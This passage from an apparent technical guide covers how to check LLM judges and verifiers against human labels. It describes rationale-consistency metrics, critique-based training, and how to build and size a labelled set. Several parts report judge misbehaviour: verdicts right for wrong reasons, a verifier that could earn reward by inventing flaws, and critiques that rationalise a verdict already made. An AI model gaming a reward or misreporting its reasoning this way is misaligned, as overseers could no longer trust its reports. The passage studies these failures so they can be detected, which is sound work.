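$$\text{rationale consistency} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N} \frac{S_k}{H_k}$$

H is the number of human reasons for pair k, and S is the highest total score of any one-to-one matching between the two lists.

The same calculation works for a verifier that judges summaries one at a time. In this invented example, readers gave three reasons for rejecting a summary:

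| Readers' reason | Closest reason in the verifier's critique | Match |
|---|---|---:|
| Claims the effect lasted a year, but the trial ran twelve weeks | "The paper has no data beyond twelve weeks, so the claim about a year is unsupported" | 1.0 |
| Leaves out that a third of the patients dropped out | "Says little about problems with the trial, such as patients leaving" | 0.5 |
| Gives the dose as 50 mg instead of 5 mg | None | 0.0 |

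The total is 1.5 out of 3, so this summary's rationale consistency is 0.5. If the critique had also listed dull style as a flaw, the result would be the same, because the formula doesn't count reasons that match nothing.

Wang, Liu and colleagues tested 19 models when GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro were among the strongest available, and the best reached only about 0.4. The limit of five reasons explains only a little of the shortfall. A judge can match at most five reasons on a list of seven, but most lists were shorter.

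OpenAI's o3 and its smaller relative o3-mini chose the better response about equally often, but o3-mini's rationale consistency was almost 50% lower. In one example, a user asked for advertisements for "Tips" with a limit of 100 characters. The experts preferred response B, noting that A never mentioned the name Tips, used hashtags and went over the limit, and that B left out the idea of playing in advance. Both models also chose B. o3 gave three of these four reasons. o3-mini gave none of them and praised B for its emojis, its clear labels and a heading that read "Under 100 Characters". The heading was accurate, but nothing in o3-mini's reasons shows that it had checked.

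The researchers call this "deceptive alignment", by which they mean only that a judge reached the right verdict for the wrong reasons. The term is misleading because in AI safety it usually refers to a model that behaves well during training to hide different goals, and nothing in the experiment suggests that o3-mini was trying to deceive anyone.

A language model matches the reasons, so the result could depend on which model is used. Replacing Qwen3 Plus with the stronger DeepSeek-R1 hardly changed the scores. Repeating the test on 207 pairs of creative-writing samples with different annotators gave a similar ranking of the models, with a rank correlation of 0.85.

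### Rewarding reasons as well as verdicts

Developers often train judges by rewarding them when their verdict matches the human one. Wang, Liu and colleagues found that this made the judge's reasons worse. They compared it with training that multiplied the reward for the verdict by a score for the reasons, so that a judge earned nothing if its verdict was wrong or if none of its reasons matched.

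| Version of the judge | Rationale consistency, HelpSteer3 | Rationale consistency, creative writing |
|---|---:|---:|
| Before this training | 0.25 | 0.24 |
| Rewarded for verdicts only | 0.21 | 0.17 |
| Rewarded for verdicts and reasons | 0.37 | 0.25 |

The gain on HelpSteer3, from 25% to 37%, is large, but the judge had been trained on other examples from that dataset. On creative writing, which was new to it, rewarding reasons prevented the decline but added only one percentage point.

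The score for reasons also depends on their order. Suppose the experts gave three reasons, and the judge lists three, of which the first and third match. The share of the judge's list that matches is 1 after the first reason and 2/3 after the third. The score is the sum of these two values divided by the number of human reasons, which is (1 + 2/3)/3, or 0.56. If the two matching reasons had come first, it would have been (1 + 1)/3, or 0.67. The judge therefore learns to start with what mattered most to the experts.

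Judges trained this way also chose the better response more often. The larger of the researchers' two models reached 82.0% accuracy on JudgeBench, a set of difficult comparisons, compared with 75.7% when trained on verdicts alone.

#### R-Align

*R-Align* (Lai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) checks only whether a critique names the decisive reasons. A second model picks out those reasons from a reference explanation and answers yes or no on whether the critique names them. Gemini 3 Pro wrote the reference explanations. For HelpSteer3, it combined the comments of several annotators. For two other datasets, it was given only which response people had preferred and inferred the reasons.

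The researchers trained one model with each of two judges that were about equally accurate on HelpSteer3, RRM-32B (74.7%) and Qwen3-14B (74.1%). Both trained models earned steadily higher rewards, but on independent tests the one trained with RRM-32B became much worse, while the one trained with Qwen3-14B improved. RRM-32B gave wrong reasons for 59% of its correct verdicts, compared with 40% for Qwen3-14B, a far larger gap than the one in their accuracy.

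Across the judges tested, the share of items with both a right verdict and right reasons correlated strongly with the quality of the models trained with them (0.92 to 0.96, depending on the benchmark). For accuracy alone, the correlation was 0.22 to 0.38. But there were only a handful of judges, and several were versions of the same model. Their accuracy on HelpSteer3 also varied by only about three points, which is too narrow a range to predict much.

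R-Align rewards a judge only if both its verdict and its reasons are right. When Qwen3-14B was trained this way, the share of its correct verdicts that had wrong reasons fell from 40% to 29%. Rewarding verdicts alone raised that share to 47%. The two trained judges were almost equally accurate, at 76.3% and 75.5%.

#### Learning from a small number of human critiques

Most datasets record which response people preferred but not why. Wang, Wang and colleagues therefore train a second model to predict how closely a critique would match a human one, and use its predictions where no human critique exists. They keep training this model as the judge changes because its predictions would otherwise become less accurate.

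They compare only the main points of each critique, and count both how many human points the judge found and how many of its own points the humans had made. Rewarding only the first would encourage the judge to list everything it could think of. On seven benchmarks, adding the reward for critiques raised average accuracy from 61.6% to 63.4%. (The paper prints the second figure as 64.8%, but the seven results average 63.4%.)

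Training on critiques sometimes had a larger effect on choosing among candidates. On HumanEval+, a set of programming tasks, a model solved 77% with one attempt. The share fell to 75% when a judge trained only on verdicts chose among eight attempts, but rose to 86% when the judge was also trained on critiques.

*EnGRICH* keeps more of the detail in human critiques. Its training data has 12,000 comparisons with human critiques and 48,000 with only a preferred response. One model learns from the human critiques to write a list of key points for any pair of responses. Another marks each key point as matched, missing or incorrect in the judge's critique. With m points matched, u missing and e incorrect, the score is

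$$\frac{2m}{2m + u + 2e}$$

A critique that gets three points right, misses one and misstates one scores 6/(6 + 1 + 2), or 0.67. Misstating a point lowers the score more than leaving it out.

The marks also help when all of the judge's attempts reach the wrong verdict. These attempts all earn the same reward, so the judge would learn nothing from them. The judge therefore revises one attempt using the key points and marks, without seeing the right answer. If the revised attempt reaches the correct verdict, it replaces the original in training.

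#### DeCert

*Judging the Justification* (Sun, Bai and colleagues, 2026) introduces DeCert, a method that scores critiques without reference explanations. It splits a critique into separate claims and scores it in three ways. *Soundness* measures whether the evidence supports the claims and whether each conclusion follows from them. A conclusion never scores higher than the weakest claim it depends on. *Coverage* measures how many of the important issues the critique addresses, using a list from another model that sees neither the critique nor the verdict. *Decision support* measures whether the claims that pass these checks are enough to justify the verdict.

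For decision support, the researchers assume the worst about anything the critique doesn't settle. Suppose a judge prefers summary A to summary B, with accuracy weighted 0.7 and completeness 0.3. The comparison on each criterion can run from −1 (B is far better) to 1 (A is far better). The critique establishes that A leads by at least 0.5 on accuracy but doesn't mention completeness, so completeness is assigned the worst case, −1. The total is 0.7 × 0.5 − 0.3 × 1 = 0.05, which is above zero, so the critique justifies choosing A. With weights of 0.6 and 0.4, the total would be −0.10 and the critique would not be enough.

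The overall score is the geometric mean of the three parts, so that two high scores can't make up for a very low one. Scores of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.1 give 0.43, while their ordinary average is 0.63.

Training with these scores, rather than on verdicts alone, raised the accuracy of an 8-billion-parameter model on RM-Bench, another set of comparisons, from 73.5% to 76.2%. The same change raised accuracy from 48.3% to 52.0% on JudgeBench, where a verdict counted only if it was right in both orders. Language models do all the checking in DeCert, so a team that uses it to test a verifier would still need people to confirm a sample of the checks.

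| Source | What the training rewards in a critique | Where the standard comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Wang, Liu and colleagues | Matching the experts' reasons, most important first | Human reasons for every example |
| Lai and colleagues | Naming the decisive reasons | Explanations by Gemini 3 Pro, some based on human comments |
| Wang, Wang and colleagues | Making the same main points as a human critique | Human critiques for some examples, predictions for the rest |
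| *EnGRICH* | Covering key points correctly | Key points from a model that learned from human critiques |
| Sun and colleagues | Sound claims that cover the main issues and justify the verdict | The candidates themselves, checked by models |

All five methods also reward the right verdict. When Wang, Liu and colleagues rewarded only the reasons, their judge's verdicts began to contradict its critiques.

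### Flaws that do not exist

A verifier can also reject a bad summary for a flaw that isn't there. Suppose a summary gives the wrong dose, and the verifier rejects it for leaving out the number of patients, which appears in the summary's second sentence. The verdict is right, but an author who relied on the critique would look for the wrong problem. Rationale consistency would give this critique no credit, but it would also give none to a critique that found a real flaw missing from the readers' list.

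*Meta-verification* addresses this by having a second model check the critique. Wang, Liu and colleagues describe how DeepSeekMath-V2, a mathematical model DeepSeek released in 2025, uses a "meta-verifier" to penalise critiques that report imaginary defects in a proof. If a critique reports a division by zero in step 4, the meta-verifier checks whether the error is there. Without this check, a verifier in training could earn its reward by giving a flawed proof a low score for a made-up reason.

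Checking one stated flaw is usually easier than finding all the flaws in a proof, because the checker knows from the critique where to look. The same should apply to a summary, if the second model has the paper. It can look up whether the trial ran for twelve weeks, for example, without having to judge the whole summary.

Models are less reliable at judging whether a critique is good overall. Wang, Wang and colleagues labelled 49 critiques by hand and had models judge them. When asked directly whether each critique was correct, Gemini 2.5 Pro agreed with the labels on 36, and the smaller GPT-5 mini on 24, no better than chance. When the models instead compared each critique's main points with those of a human critique, agreement rose to 45 and 42.

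The test is small, and its labels count a true but trivial critique as flawed. A model that only checks whether the stated flaws exist would accept such a critique. Meta-verification can therefore remove invented flaws, but a team still needs its readers' reasons to tell whether the verifier identifies what matters.

### Critiques that justify a verdict already made

The score may not depend on the critique, even though the model writes the critique first. Reading the summary may already make one verdict more likely, and the model may then write a critique that supports it, which psychologists call *rationalisation* when people do it.

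Wang, Liu and colleagues looked for signs of rationalisation in the reasons their judges gave. Before training, 18% of the reasons praised one response without comparing it to the other. After training on verdicts alone, 62% did. The researchers suggest that the judge often picked a winner first and then praised it. When they also rewarded the reasons, one-sided praise almost disappeared. This pattern fits rationalisation but doesn't prove it, because a judge could compare two responses carefully and then write only about the better one.

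A more direct test is to change the critique and see whether the score changes. In the invented critique of the sleep-trial summary, which ended in a score of 0.2, a team could delete the sentences about the trial's length, keep the praise for the main result, and have the model calculate the score again. A jump to 0.8 would mean the score depended on the deleted sentences, while a score still near 0.2 would mean they made little difference.

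*MM-RLHF* ran a test of this kind by giving its model human critiques in place of the model's own. The model's accuracy rose sharply, so its scores depended on the critiques.

Even then, an early leaning could have shaped what the model wrote. To test for this, the team can make an irrelevant change, such as adding a note that a famous professor wrote the summary. If the verifier then stops mentioning the trial's length, the note has influenced the critique as well as the score. A reader who saw only the new critique could not detect that influence.

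One remedy is to have the verifier collect its evidence before scoring. First, it lists the claims in the summary and quotes the passage in the paper that supports or contradicts each one, without giving a verdict. A program saves the list and confirms that the quotations appear in the paper. The model then scores the summary from the saved list, which it can't change, so it can't adjust the evidence to suit a score. The model could still select evidence in a biased way in the first step, so requiring an entry for every claim in the summary is safer than letting the model choose which claims to check.

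In a related experiment, Feng and colleagues fixed the criteria in advance instead of the evidence. Each judge wrote its criteria once per question and used them for every pair of answers. On the hard items, this reduced intra-pair instability by 16.1% and ranking violations by 11.0%. The researchers conclude that without fixed criteria, judges apply different standards to different pairs. Listing the same criteria in every prompt for paper summaries can provide much of this benefit.

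### Flaws that the annotators missed

Comparing a verifier's reasons with human ones assumes that the human reasons are a good standard. Annotators overlook flaws, and Sun and colleagues point out that a critique can differ from a reference explanation and still be valid. A verifier that found five serious flaws, none of which the annotators had listed, would score zero on rationale consistency.

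The HelpSteer3 lists do leave out some reasonable points. In one conversation, a user claimed that "Geoffrey Hurd" had admitted being hypnotised by Margaret Thatcher. Her ministers included Geoffrey Howe and Douglas Hurd, so the user had probably mixed up two names. One annotator noted that Hurd's first name was Douglas, but GPT-5 dropped the comment when it prepared the list, because it wasn't a criticism of either response. When GPT-5 later judged the responses, it criticised one of them for mentioning only Howe and overlooking Hurd. That was a fair point, and it earned no credit. (GPT-5 still scored 100% on this item, because its other reasons covered the whole list.)

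The advertisement example is also ambiguous. The experts took "Tips" to be the name of a product, but the user, whose wording was clumsy, may have been asking for advertisements that offer tips. A judge that read the request this way would have had no reason to mention a missing product name.

Lai and colleagues conclude that the objection matters more in theory than in practice. They argue that if many different explanations were equally valid, strong models would often disagree with the reference explanations. But on HelpSteer3, GPT-5 with extended reasoning gave the wrong reasons for only 12% of its correct verdicts. The argument is somewhat convincing, although Gemini 3 Pro both wrote the reference explanations and checked the critiques. Strong language models may detect and miss similar things. If so, their agreement would be weak evidence of what a careful human reader would find.

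The same 12% helps explain why rationale consistency is so low. Both metrics use HelpSteer3, but R-Align measures only whether a critique names the decisive reasons, while rationale consistency counts every reason on the list. A strong judge can usually find the main problem and still miss more than half of the smaller ones, so a rationale consistency of 0.4 doesn't mean 60% of the judge's reasons are wrong.

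The objection is also a weak defense of o3-mini in the advertisement example. The model treated a heading as evidence that the response kept to the limit, and it missed problems that anyone could confirm by reading the text. Its reasons did not identify flaws that the experts had overlooked.

A team can tell the two situations apart by having people check the reasons that matched nothing. Suppose a verifier gives 200 reasons for rejecting summaries, and 80 of them match the readers' lists. Two readers compare the other 120 with the papers and find that 50 are true and important, 30 are true but trivial, and 40 are false. Matching alone would have treated all 120 the same way, although 50 identify problems that the first readers missed.

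A fluent critique can persuade a reader that a trivial point is serious. It therefore helps to rewrite the reasons in a plain, uniform style and mix in some from people, so that readers can't tell which ones the verifier wrote.

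## Building the human-labelled set

The error rates in the running example, 90% and 30%, depend on who labelled the 200 summaries, where the summaries came from and how many there were. The same verifier could look much better or worse on another set.

### Who should do the labelling

SummEval is a collection of 1,600 machine-written summaries of news articles. Three experts and five crowdworkers (people paid to do small online tasks) rated every summary from 1 to 5 for coherence, consistency, fluency and relevance. Narayanan (2026), in *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge*, had a language model score the same summaries. Its scores had an average correlation of 0.55 with the experts' ratings but only 0.04 with the crowdworkers'.

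The crowdworkers don't seem to have been careless, because their ratings agreed with each other. One crowdworker's ratings had a correlation of about 0.62 with the average of the other four. But the system that wrote the summary, one of 16, accounted for only about 1% of the variation in their ratings, no more than chance would produce, while the choice of article accounted for 11% to 16%. In the experts' ratings, the system accounted for 18% to 34%. Narayanan does not identify the cause, and the crowdworkers and experts also followed different procedures.

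Either group would have passed a check that measured only whether labellers agreed with each other, so it is safer to test people on the task itself. For example, a team can give prospective labellers a dozen summaries with planted errors, such as a dose of 50 mg instead of 5 mg, and see who finds them. *A Scoping Review of LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare and the MedJUDGE Framework* (2026) found that 13 of 49 studies had no expert validators and that the median study had three.

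Some questions are too vague to label reliably. In *Historical Backtesting for Scientific Question Discovery* (2026), a non-expert and a professional annotation team independently labelled 90 items from abstracts alone. Their Cohen's kappa (0 for chance, 1 for perfect agreement) was only 0.17. Language models agreed with each other at about 0.6 on the same items, so a researcher who compared only the models would have thought the labels fairly reliable. When two readers agree this little, researchers should find out why before paying for more labels.

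### Written criteria and independent labels

Readers need a written rule for what counts as acceptable. Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues (2025), in *No Free Labels*, asked financial professionals to grade models' answers to business and finance questions, and told them to mark an answer wrong if any part was wrong. The graders had a reference solution and could look things up, but not use chatbots. A rule for summaries might be: "Unacceptable if it misstates the main result or makes any claim the paper does not support. Ignore style." A more lenient rule could also work, as long as the verifier's prompt contains the same rule. Otherwise the verifier may disagree with the readers only because it applies a different standard.

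It helps to try the rule on 20 or 30 summaries first. The readers compare their labels, discuss the differences and rewrite any unclear parts of the rule. Those summaries then belong with the tuning data, since the readers have already discussed them.

Readers should not see the verifier's verdict or critique, because a well-written critique could persuade them to agree with it. They also should not know which model wrote a summary. In *Damage Predicts Recovery*, Ye, Hazra and colleagues (2026) checked two model judges against human labels. One of the researchers labelled the answers using written scoring rules, without seeing either judge's verdict or which version of a model had produced each answer.

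One reader per summary is rarely enough. *LLM Validation Makes Minimal-Pair Benchmarks Easier for Language Models* (2026) looked at test items made of two nearly identical sentences, one of which is supposed to be ungrammatical. A single human judge found only about half of the flawed items that a majority of other judges had found. If three readers are each right 85% of the time and make their mistakes independently, their majority is right 94% of the time:

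$$0.85^3 + 3 \times 0.85^2 \times 0.15 = 0.94$$

The gain from real readers is smaller than this, because they tend to miss the same subtle errors. More labels per summary also make it easier to tell which readers are unreliable. *BayesJudge* (2026) describes a statistical method that estimates each rater's typical errors from SummEval. With only one expert and one crowdworker, their estimated error patterns were barely distinguishable.

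When readers disagree about a fact, such as the length of a trial, someone should check the paper instead of counting votes. The team should discuss other disagreements, but only after saving the original labels. The SummEval experts rated everything twice and could see each other's earlier scores in the second round. Their agreement (Krippendorff's alpha) rose from 0.41 to 0.71, but the second figure is weak evidence of how closely independent experts would agree.

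Some cases stay unclear after labelling. Krumdick and colleagues collected three labels for each of 1,200 answers, with "not sure" as an option. The labels were unanimous for 54% of the answers. The researchers left out the 14% that had no consensus or a consensus of "not sure". That is reasonable for studying clear right and wrong answers, but a verifier in use will still have to judge unclear summaries, so a team should report the verifier's error rates with and without them.

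### Which summaries to label

The summaries should come from the model that will write them in practice, with the same prompt and settings. A verifier that catches a weak model's crude errors may miss a strong model's plausible ones. This matters even more if the same model is also the verifier. Krumdick and colleagues found that judges, on average, were more likely to mark a wrong answer as right when they had written it themselves. *Doubly-Robust LLM-as-a-Judge* treats this as a general sampling problem, in which estimates go wrong if the raters or outputs differ from those in actual use. Language is a common example. *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge in Multilingual Settings and for Low-Resource Languages* (2026) describes studies that relied on a judge in several languages without comparing it with human judgements in all of them.

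If the verifier will choose among several summaries of the same paper, the set needs several summaries per paper. With only one per paper, a verifier could do well by accepting summaries of simple papers and rejecting those of difficult ones, which wouldn't help it choose the best of eight summaries of one paper.

Summaries of the same paper are not independent, because a verifier that misunderstands the paper may misjudge all of them. If a set has m summaries per paper, and the verifier's errors on them have a correlation of r, dividing the number of labels by 1 + (m − 1)r gives the equivalent number of independent labels. With four summaries per paper and a correlation of 0.2, 100 labels are worth about 63 independent ones.

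#### Oversampling and reweighting

A random sample may contain very few of the cases that matter. In one of the sets of sentence pairs, only 5.5% were flawed. If unacceptable summaries were that rare, 200 random summaries would include about 11 of them, too few to estimate a false-accept rate. The team can label more of the hard or rare cases, then weight each label by the number of summaries it represents.

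Suppose a batch has 1,800 summaries of ordinary papers and 200 of papers that found no effect, which the summarising model often gets wrong. The readers label 100 of each, chosen at random:

| | Ordinary papers | Papers that found no effect |
|---|---:|---:|
| Summaries in the batch | 1,800 | 200 |
| Summaries labelled | 100 | 100 |
| Each label stands for | 18 | 2 |
| Unacceptable, according to readers | 20 | 50 |
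| Of these, accepted by the verifier | 5 | 25 |

Without weights, the false-accept rate would be 30/70, or 43%. With weights, it is

$$\frac{5 \times 18 + 25 \times 2}{20 \times 18 + 50 \times 2} = \frac{140}{460} = 0.30$$

The weighted figure describes this batch. The separate rates, 25% for ordinary papers and 50% for papers that found no effect, are also useful because the next batch may have a different mix. A false-accept rate depends on what kinds of bad summaries there are, not on how many.

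Ye and colleagues instead oversampled answers on which their two judges disagreed. The judges disagreed on 252 of 3,000 answers, and the researchers labelled all of these and 252 of the rest. After weighting to correct for the oversampling, one judge matched the human labels 91.4% of the time. Without weights, the figure would have been roughly 77%, because the judges had disagreed on half the labelled answers.

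Some studies deliberately leave the weights out. *Token Distribution versus Data Volume* (2026), a study of meeting summaries, sampled facts by the judge's label and by domain to see whether the judge worked in every domain. Its agreement figures therefore don't estimate agreement on the full test set. When the annotators agreed with each other but not with the judge, the judge had been too lenient in 87% to 94% of cases. A team that sees this pattern has good reason to collect extra unacceptable summaries.

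To find unacceptable summaries, the team has to label a random sample of the summaries that the verifier accepted, as well as looking through those it rejected. If all the unacceptable summaries in the set came from the rejected ones, the measured false-accept rate would be zero by construction.

### Separate labels for tuning and testing

Most teams revise a verifier's prompt when they see its mistakes. Each revision fits the prompt more closely to the labelled summaries, partly by correcting real errors and partly by matching quirks of that sample. The labels used to revise the prompt therefore can't show how well the verifier will do on new summaries.

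AutoCalibrate, a method that Liu, Yang and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Calibrating LLM-Based Evaluator*, is an early example of using labels to write the criteria. It works as follows:

1. GPT-4 reads a few summaries with experts' scores and infers what criteria the experts used. It does this many times with different examples.
2. Each draft goes into a scoring prompt, and the method keeps the drafts whose scores correlate best with the experts' scores.
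3. GPT-4 sees cases where a draft led to a very different score from the expert's, and revises the draft.
4. The method chooses the draft or revision with the highest correlation.

One revision added that a fluent summary should have the right format and not be, for example, a list of bullet points. The experts may have been applying such a rule even though no one had written it down. The average rank correlation with the experts rose from 0.49 without criteria to 0.53 with them on SummEval, and from 0.58 to 0.64 on NewsRoom, another set of news summaries.

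Liu and colleagues describe using one set of labels to draft, filter and choose the criteria, and don't describe a separate test set. Their settings for summaries produced 60 first drafts for each quality they scored. Choosing the best of so many makes the result look better than it is. Suppose 60 prompts would each agree with readers 80% of the time in the long run, and a team tries them all on the same 200 summaries. If the prompts' errors were independent, the best one would agree with readers on about 87% of those summaries, and the extra 7 points would be luck. Real prompts make many of the same errors, so the inflation would be smaller, but the team would need new labels to measure it.

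The team should therefore split its labels before it starts. With 300 labelled summaries, it might use 100 to revise the prompt and choose the cut-off, and keep 200 for a single test at the end. All summaries of one paper should go into the same part, or the verifier's prompt may be tuned to papers that appear again in the test. If the team revises the prompt again after a disappointing test result, those 200 labels become tuning data and it needs new ones. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) gives similar advice, and adds that a team comparing several systems on the same inputs should label every system's output for each input it selects.

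### How many labels are enough

The 30% false-accept rate in the running example comes from 100 unacceptable summaries. Another 100 would probably have given a slightly different figure. A 95% confidence interval expresses this uncertainty. If the team repeated the whole exercise many times, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true rate. The Wilson interval is a good choice for rates near 0% or 100%. For an observed rate p from n labels, its ends are

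$$\frac{p + \dfrac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\dfrac{p(1-p)}{n} + \dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \dfrac{z^2}{n}}, \qquad z = 1.96$$

| | Observed rate | 100 labels per class | 400 labels per class |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| True-accept rate | 90% | 83% to 94% | 87% to 93% |
| False-accept rate | 30% | 22% to 40% | 26% to 35% |

Collecting four times as many labels makes the intervals about half as wide. With 100 labels per class, the verifier might let through fewer than a quarter of the bad summaries or as many as two-fifths. The value of narrowing that range depends on what the team plans to do. At 15 minutes per summary, labelling 800 summaries (400 per class) would take one reader 200 hours, or 600 hours in total if three readers each labelled them all. If only a quarter of summaries are unacceptable, the team would have to read about 1,600 randomly chosen summaries to find 400 unacceptable ones.

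Small subgroups need particular care because they give imprecise error rates. If the set has 20 unacceptable summaries from one field and the verifier rejects them all, the interval for its false-accept rate still runs from 0% to 16%.

Few experts may be available to label the set. *Vintage Code, Modern Judges* (Fandina, Amram and colleagues, 2025) describes this problem for old programming languages such as COBOL and proposes SparseAlign, a framework for comparing a judge with sparse human labels. A small set can still reveal serious problems, but it leaves the error rates very uncertain. For example, if a verifier accepts 8 of 25 unacceptable summaries, the 95% confidence interval for its false-acceptance rate is 17% to 52%.

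#### Keeping the human ratings as data

Teams often use human labels to show that a verifier agrees with people, then report only the verifier's scores. Kim (2026), in *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges*, proposes a two-stage design that keeps the human labels in the final estimate. The model rates every item, then people rate a random sample. To estimate the average human rating, such as the share of summaries that readers would accept, the team takes the model's average and corrects it by the average difference between human and model ratings in the sample. Because the sample is random, the estimate is valid even if the model is a poor judge, though it is less precise.

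The sample size depends on how well the model predicts human ratings. Write n\* for the number of human ratings the team would need without a model, N for the number of model ratings, and R² for the share of the variation in human ratings that the model's ratings predict. Rearranging Kim's formula gives the number of human ratings needed:

$$n = \frac{N}{1 + \dfrac{N/n^{*} - 1}{1 - R^2}}$$

In Kim's example, R² is 0.70 and a study without a model would need 200 human ratings (n). With 2,000 model ratings, 65 human ratings are enough. With 400 model ratings, the formula gives 93, so 100 human ratings would be enough. Each additional model rating reduces the number of human ratings needed by less, and that number never falls below n(1 − R²), which is 60 here.

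The verifier in the running example predicts human labels less well. If half the summaries in a batch are acceptable, its R² is about 0.375, and 130 human labels plus 2,000 verifier verdicts would replace 200 human labels. That still saves about a third of the human reading, even though the verifier accepts 30% of bad summaries. Kim also shows that a study can save more by assigning extra human ratings to the kinds of items the model predicts poorly.

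The formula applies to the precision of an average rating, so it doesn't replace the intervals for the verifier's error rates. It also needs an estimate of R² from a pilot study. If that estimate is too high, the team will collect too few human ratings, so Kim recommends a cautious value. Finally, the design assumes that the human ratings are correct.

### Labels that are wrong

Wrong labels can make a verifier look worse than it is. Suppose 10 of the 100 "unacceptable" summaries in the running example were actually fine, and the verifier accepted nine of them, its usual rate for good summaries. Only 21 of its 30 apparent false accepts would be real, out of 90 bad summaries, so its false-accept rate would be 23% instead of 30%. Wrong labels can also make a verifier look better than it is, if the readers and the verifier miss the same flaws.

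The summaries on which the readers and the verifier disagree are a good place to look for wrong labels. But correcting only those labels would favour the verifier, because the mistakes it shares with the readers would remain. The team should also recheck a random sample of the summaries on which they agree.

Reference answers can be wrong too. Krumdick and colleagues checked 40 GPT-4-written reference answers in MT-Bench, a widely used benchmark, and found 15 that were incorrect or reached the right answer by invalid reasoning. They corrected these and also had financial experts write 160 new questions with answers, which took about an hour each. They then asked five models to judge other models' answers, and checked whether each judge could answer the questions itself. The table gives GPT-4o's agreement with the experts (Cohen's kappa) when it graded one answer at a time:

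| Reference answer in the prompt | Questions GPT-4o had answered correctly | Questions it had got wrong |
|---|---:|---:|
| None | 0.46 | 0.16 |
| Its own | 0.52 | 0.13 |
| Written by a human expert | 0.59 | 0.81 |

GPT-4o was a poor judge of answers to questions it couldn't answer itself when it had no expert's reference answer. Current models can answer many more questions, but a verifier may still judge poorly when the work is at the limit of its ability. A labelled set should include such work, because error rates measured on easy requests won't apply to it.

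Whether a reference was correct mattered more than whether a person had written it. On questions where experts had confirmed that GPT-4o's answer was correct, the five judges' overall agreement with the experts was 0.69 with human references, 0.61 with GPT-4o's answers, 0.46 with no reference, and 0.21 with a deliberately wrong one. For summaries, a team could have a model list each paper's main results, have a person correct the list, and give it to both the readers and the verifier.

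### When more than one label is reasonable

Readers can also disagree without anyone being wrong. In *When Agreement Hides Disagreement*, He, Shan and colleagues (2026) studied ratings of 400 commit messages, the short notes programmers write to describe a change to their code. Six people rated each message from 0 to 4 on how well it explained the reason for the change, and all six agreed on only 21% of the messages. Researchers usually reduce such ratings to their median, but the median is 2 whether all six people give a 2 or they split 0, 0, 2, 2, 4, 4.

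Looking only at disputed items also puts the readers at a disadvantage, because the items are chosen for the readers' disagreement, while the verifier has no part in the selection. The readers are therefore bound to look inconsistent. He et al. tested this on summaries of computer code by treating one human rater as the judge. On disputed items, that rater showed the same apparent advantage over the other raters as GPT-4 Turbo had. A team with enough readers can avoid this by using some to identify disputed summaries and others to measure agreement.

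Sometimes one reader considers both labels reasonable. A summary might say that a drug "works" when the trial found a small average benefit. Whether that is acceptable depends on how much precision the audience needs. Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025), in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*, point out that a reader who must choose one label has to resolve this somehow, and a model may resolve it differently. In this invented example, ten readers judge two summaries:

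| | Summary A | Summary B |
|---|---:|---:|
| Consider only "acceptable" reasonable | 6 | 2 |
| Consider only "unacceptable" reasonable | 4 | 0 |
| Consider either label reasonable | 0 | 8 |
| Choose "acceptable" if they must pick one | 6 | 6 |

If half of the undecided readers choose each label, A and B get identical votes. But four readers could reasonably call A unacceptable, and eight could say the same of B. A team that wants to withhold any summary most readers could reasonably reject should withhold B and keep A, but it can't distinguish the two using the votes alone. Guerdan and colleagues prove that the number of readers who could reasonably choose each label can't be recovered from single choices unless the instructions cover every such case, for instance with a "maybe" option for when both labels are reasonable.

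If the instructions can't cover every case, they recommend asking people and models to select all the labels they consider reasonable. The team then compares the share that selected each label. For summary B, the readers' shares are 1.0 for "acceptable" and 0.8 for "unacceptable". If a verifier is asked many times and its shares are 0.9 and 0.6, the squared differences add up to 0.1² + 0.2² = 0.05. The average of this total over all summaries measures how well the verifier matches the readers.

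In tests with 11 rating tasks and nine language models, choosing a judge by the usual comparison with people's single choices gave results up to 31% worse than comparing it with all the labels people considered reasonable. The existing datasets contained only single choices, so the researchers had to simulate the other reasonable labels, and the size of the loss depends on their assumptions. They also found that 100 items with both kinds of label were almost enough to correct a larger set of single choices.

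A majority vote works well when the question has one right answer and readers differ mostly because someone made a mistake. It works less well when careful readers understand the paper and still disagree. If 60% of readers would accept a summary, the majority label is "acceptable", and a verifier score of 0.95 counts as better than one of 0.6, although 0.6 describes the readers more accurately. Keeping the distribution of labels avoids this, but the distribution for a single summary is very uncertain. If six of ten readers accept a summary, the 95% interval for the share of all such readers who would accept it runs from 31% to 83%. With three readers per summary, the labels are more useful for measuring how well a verifier does across hundreds of disputed summaries than for deciding what its score should have been on any one.

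## Measuring agreement with human judgement

In the running example, the verifier and the human readers gave the same verdict on 160 of 200 summaries, a *raw agreement* of 0.80. Some agreement is expected by chance. A verifier that accepted 60% of the summaries at random would still match the readers on about half.

### Cohen's kappa

*Cohen's kappa* measures how much two raters agree beyond chance, as a share of the most they could:

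$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here p_o is the observed agreement, and p_e is the agreement expected if each rater kept the same acceptance rate but their verdicts were unrelated. The readers accept 50% of the summaries and the verifier accepts 60%. If their verdicts were unrelated, both would accept 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.30 of the summaries and both would reject 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.20, so p_e is 0.50. With p_o at 0.80, kappa is (0.80 − 0.50)/(1 − 0.50) = 0.60.

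Now suppose only 30% of the summaries are acceptable. The same verifier still accepts 90% of the good ones and 30% of the bad ones. It agrees with the readers on 0.27 + 0.49 = 0.76 of the summaries and accepts 48% of them. Chance agreement is 0.3 × 0.48 + 0.7 × 0.52 = 0.508, and kappa falls to 0.51.

| Share of acceptable summaries | Raw agreement | Chance agreement | Kappa |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
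| 10% | 0.72 | 0.61 | 0.28 |
| 30% | 0.76 | 0.51 | 0.51 |
| 50% | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| 90% | 0.88 | 0.77 | 0.47 |

The verifier's error rates are the same in all four rows. A kappa from one dataset therefore can't be applied to another with a different mix, but anyone who has the error rates can calculate kappa for any mix.

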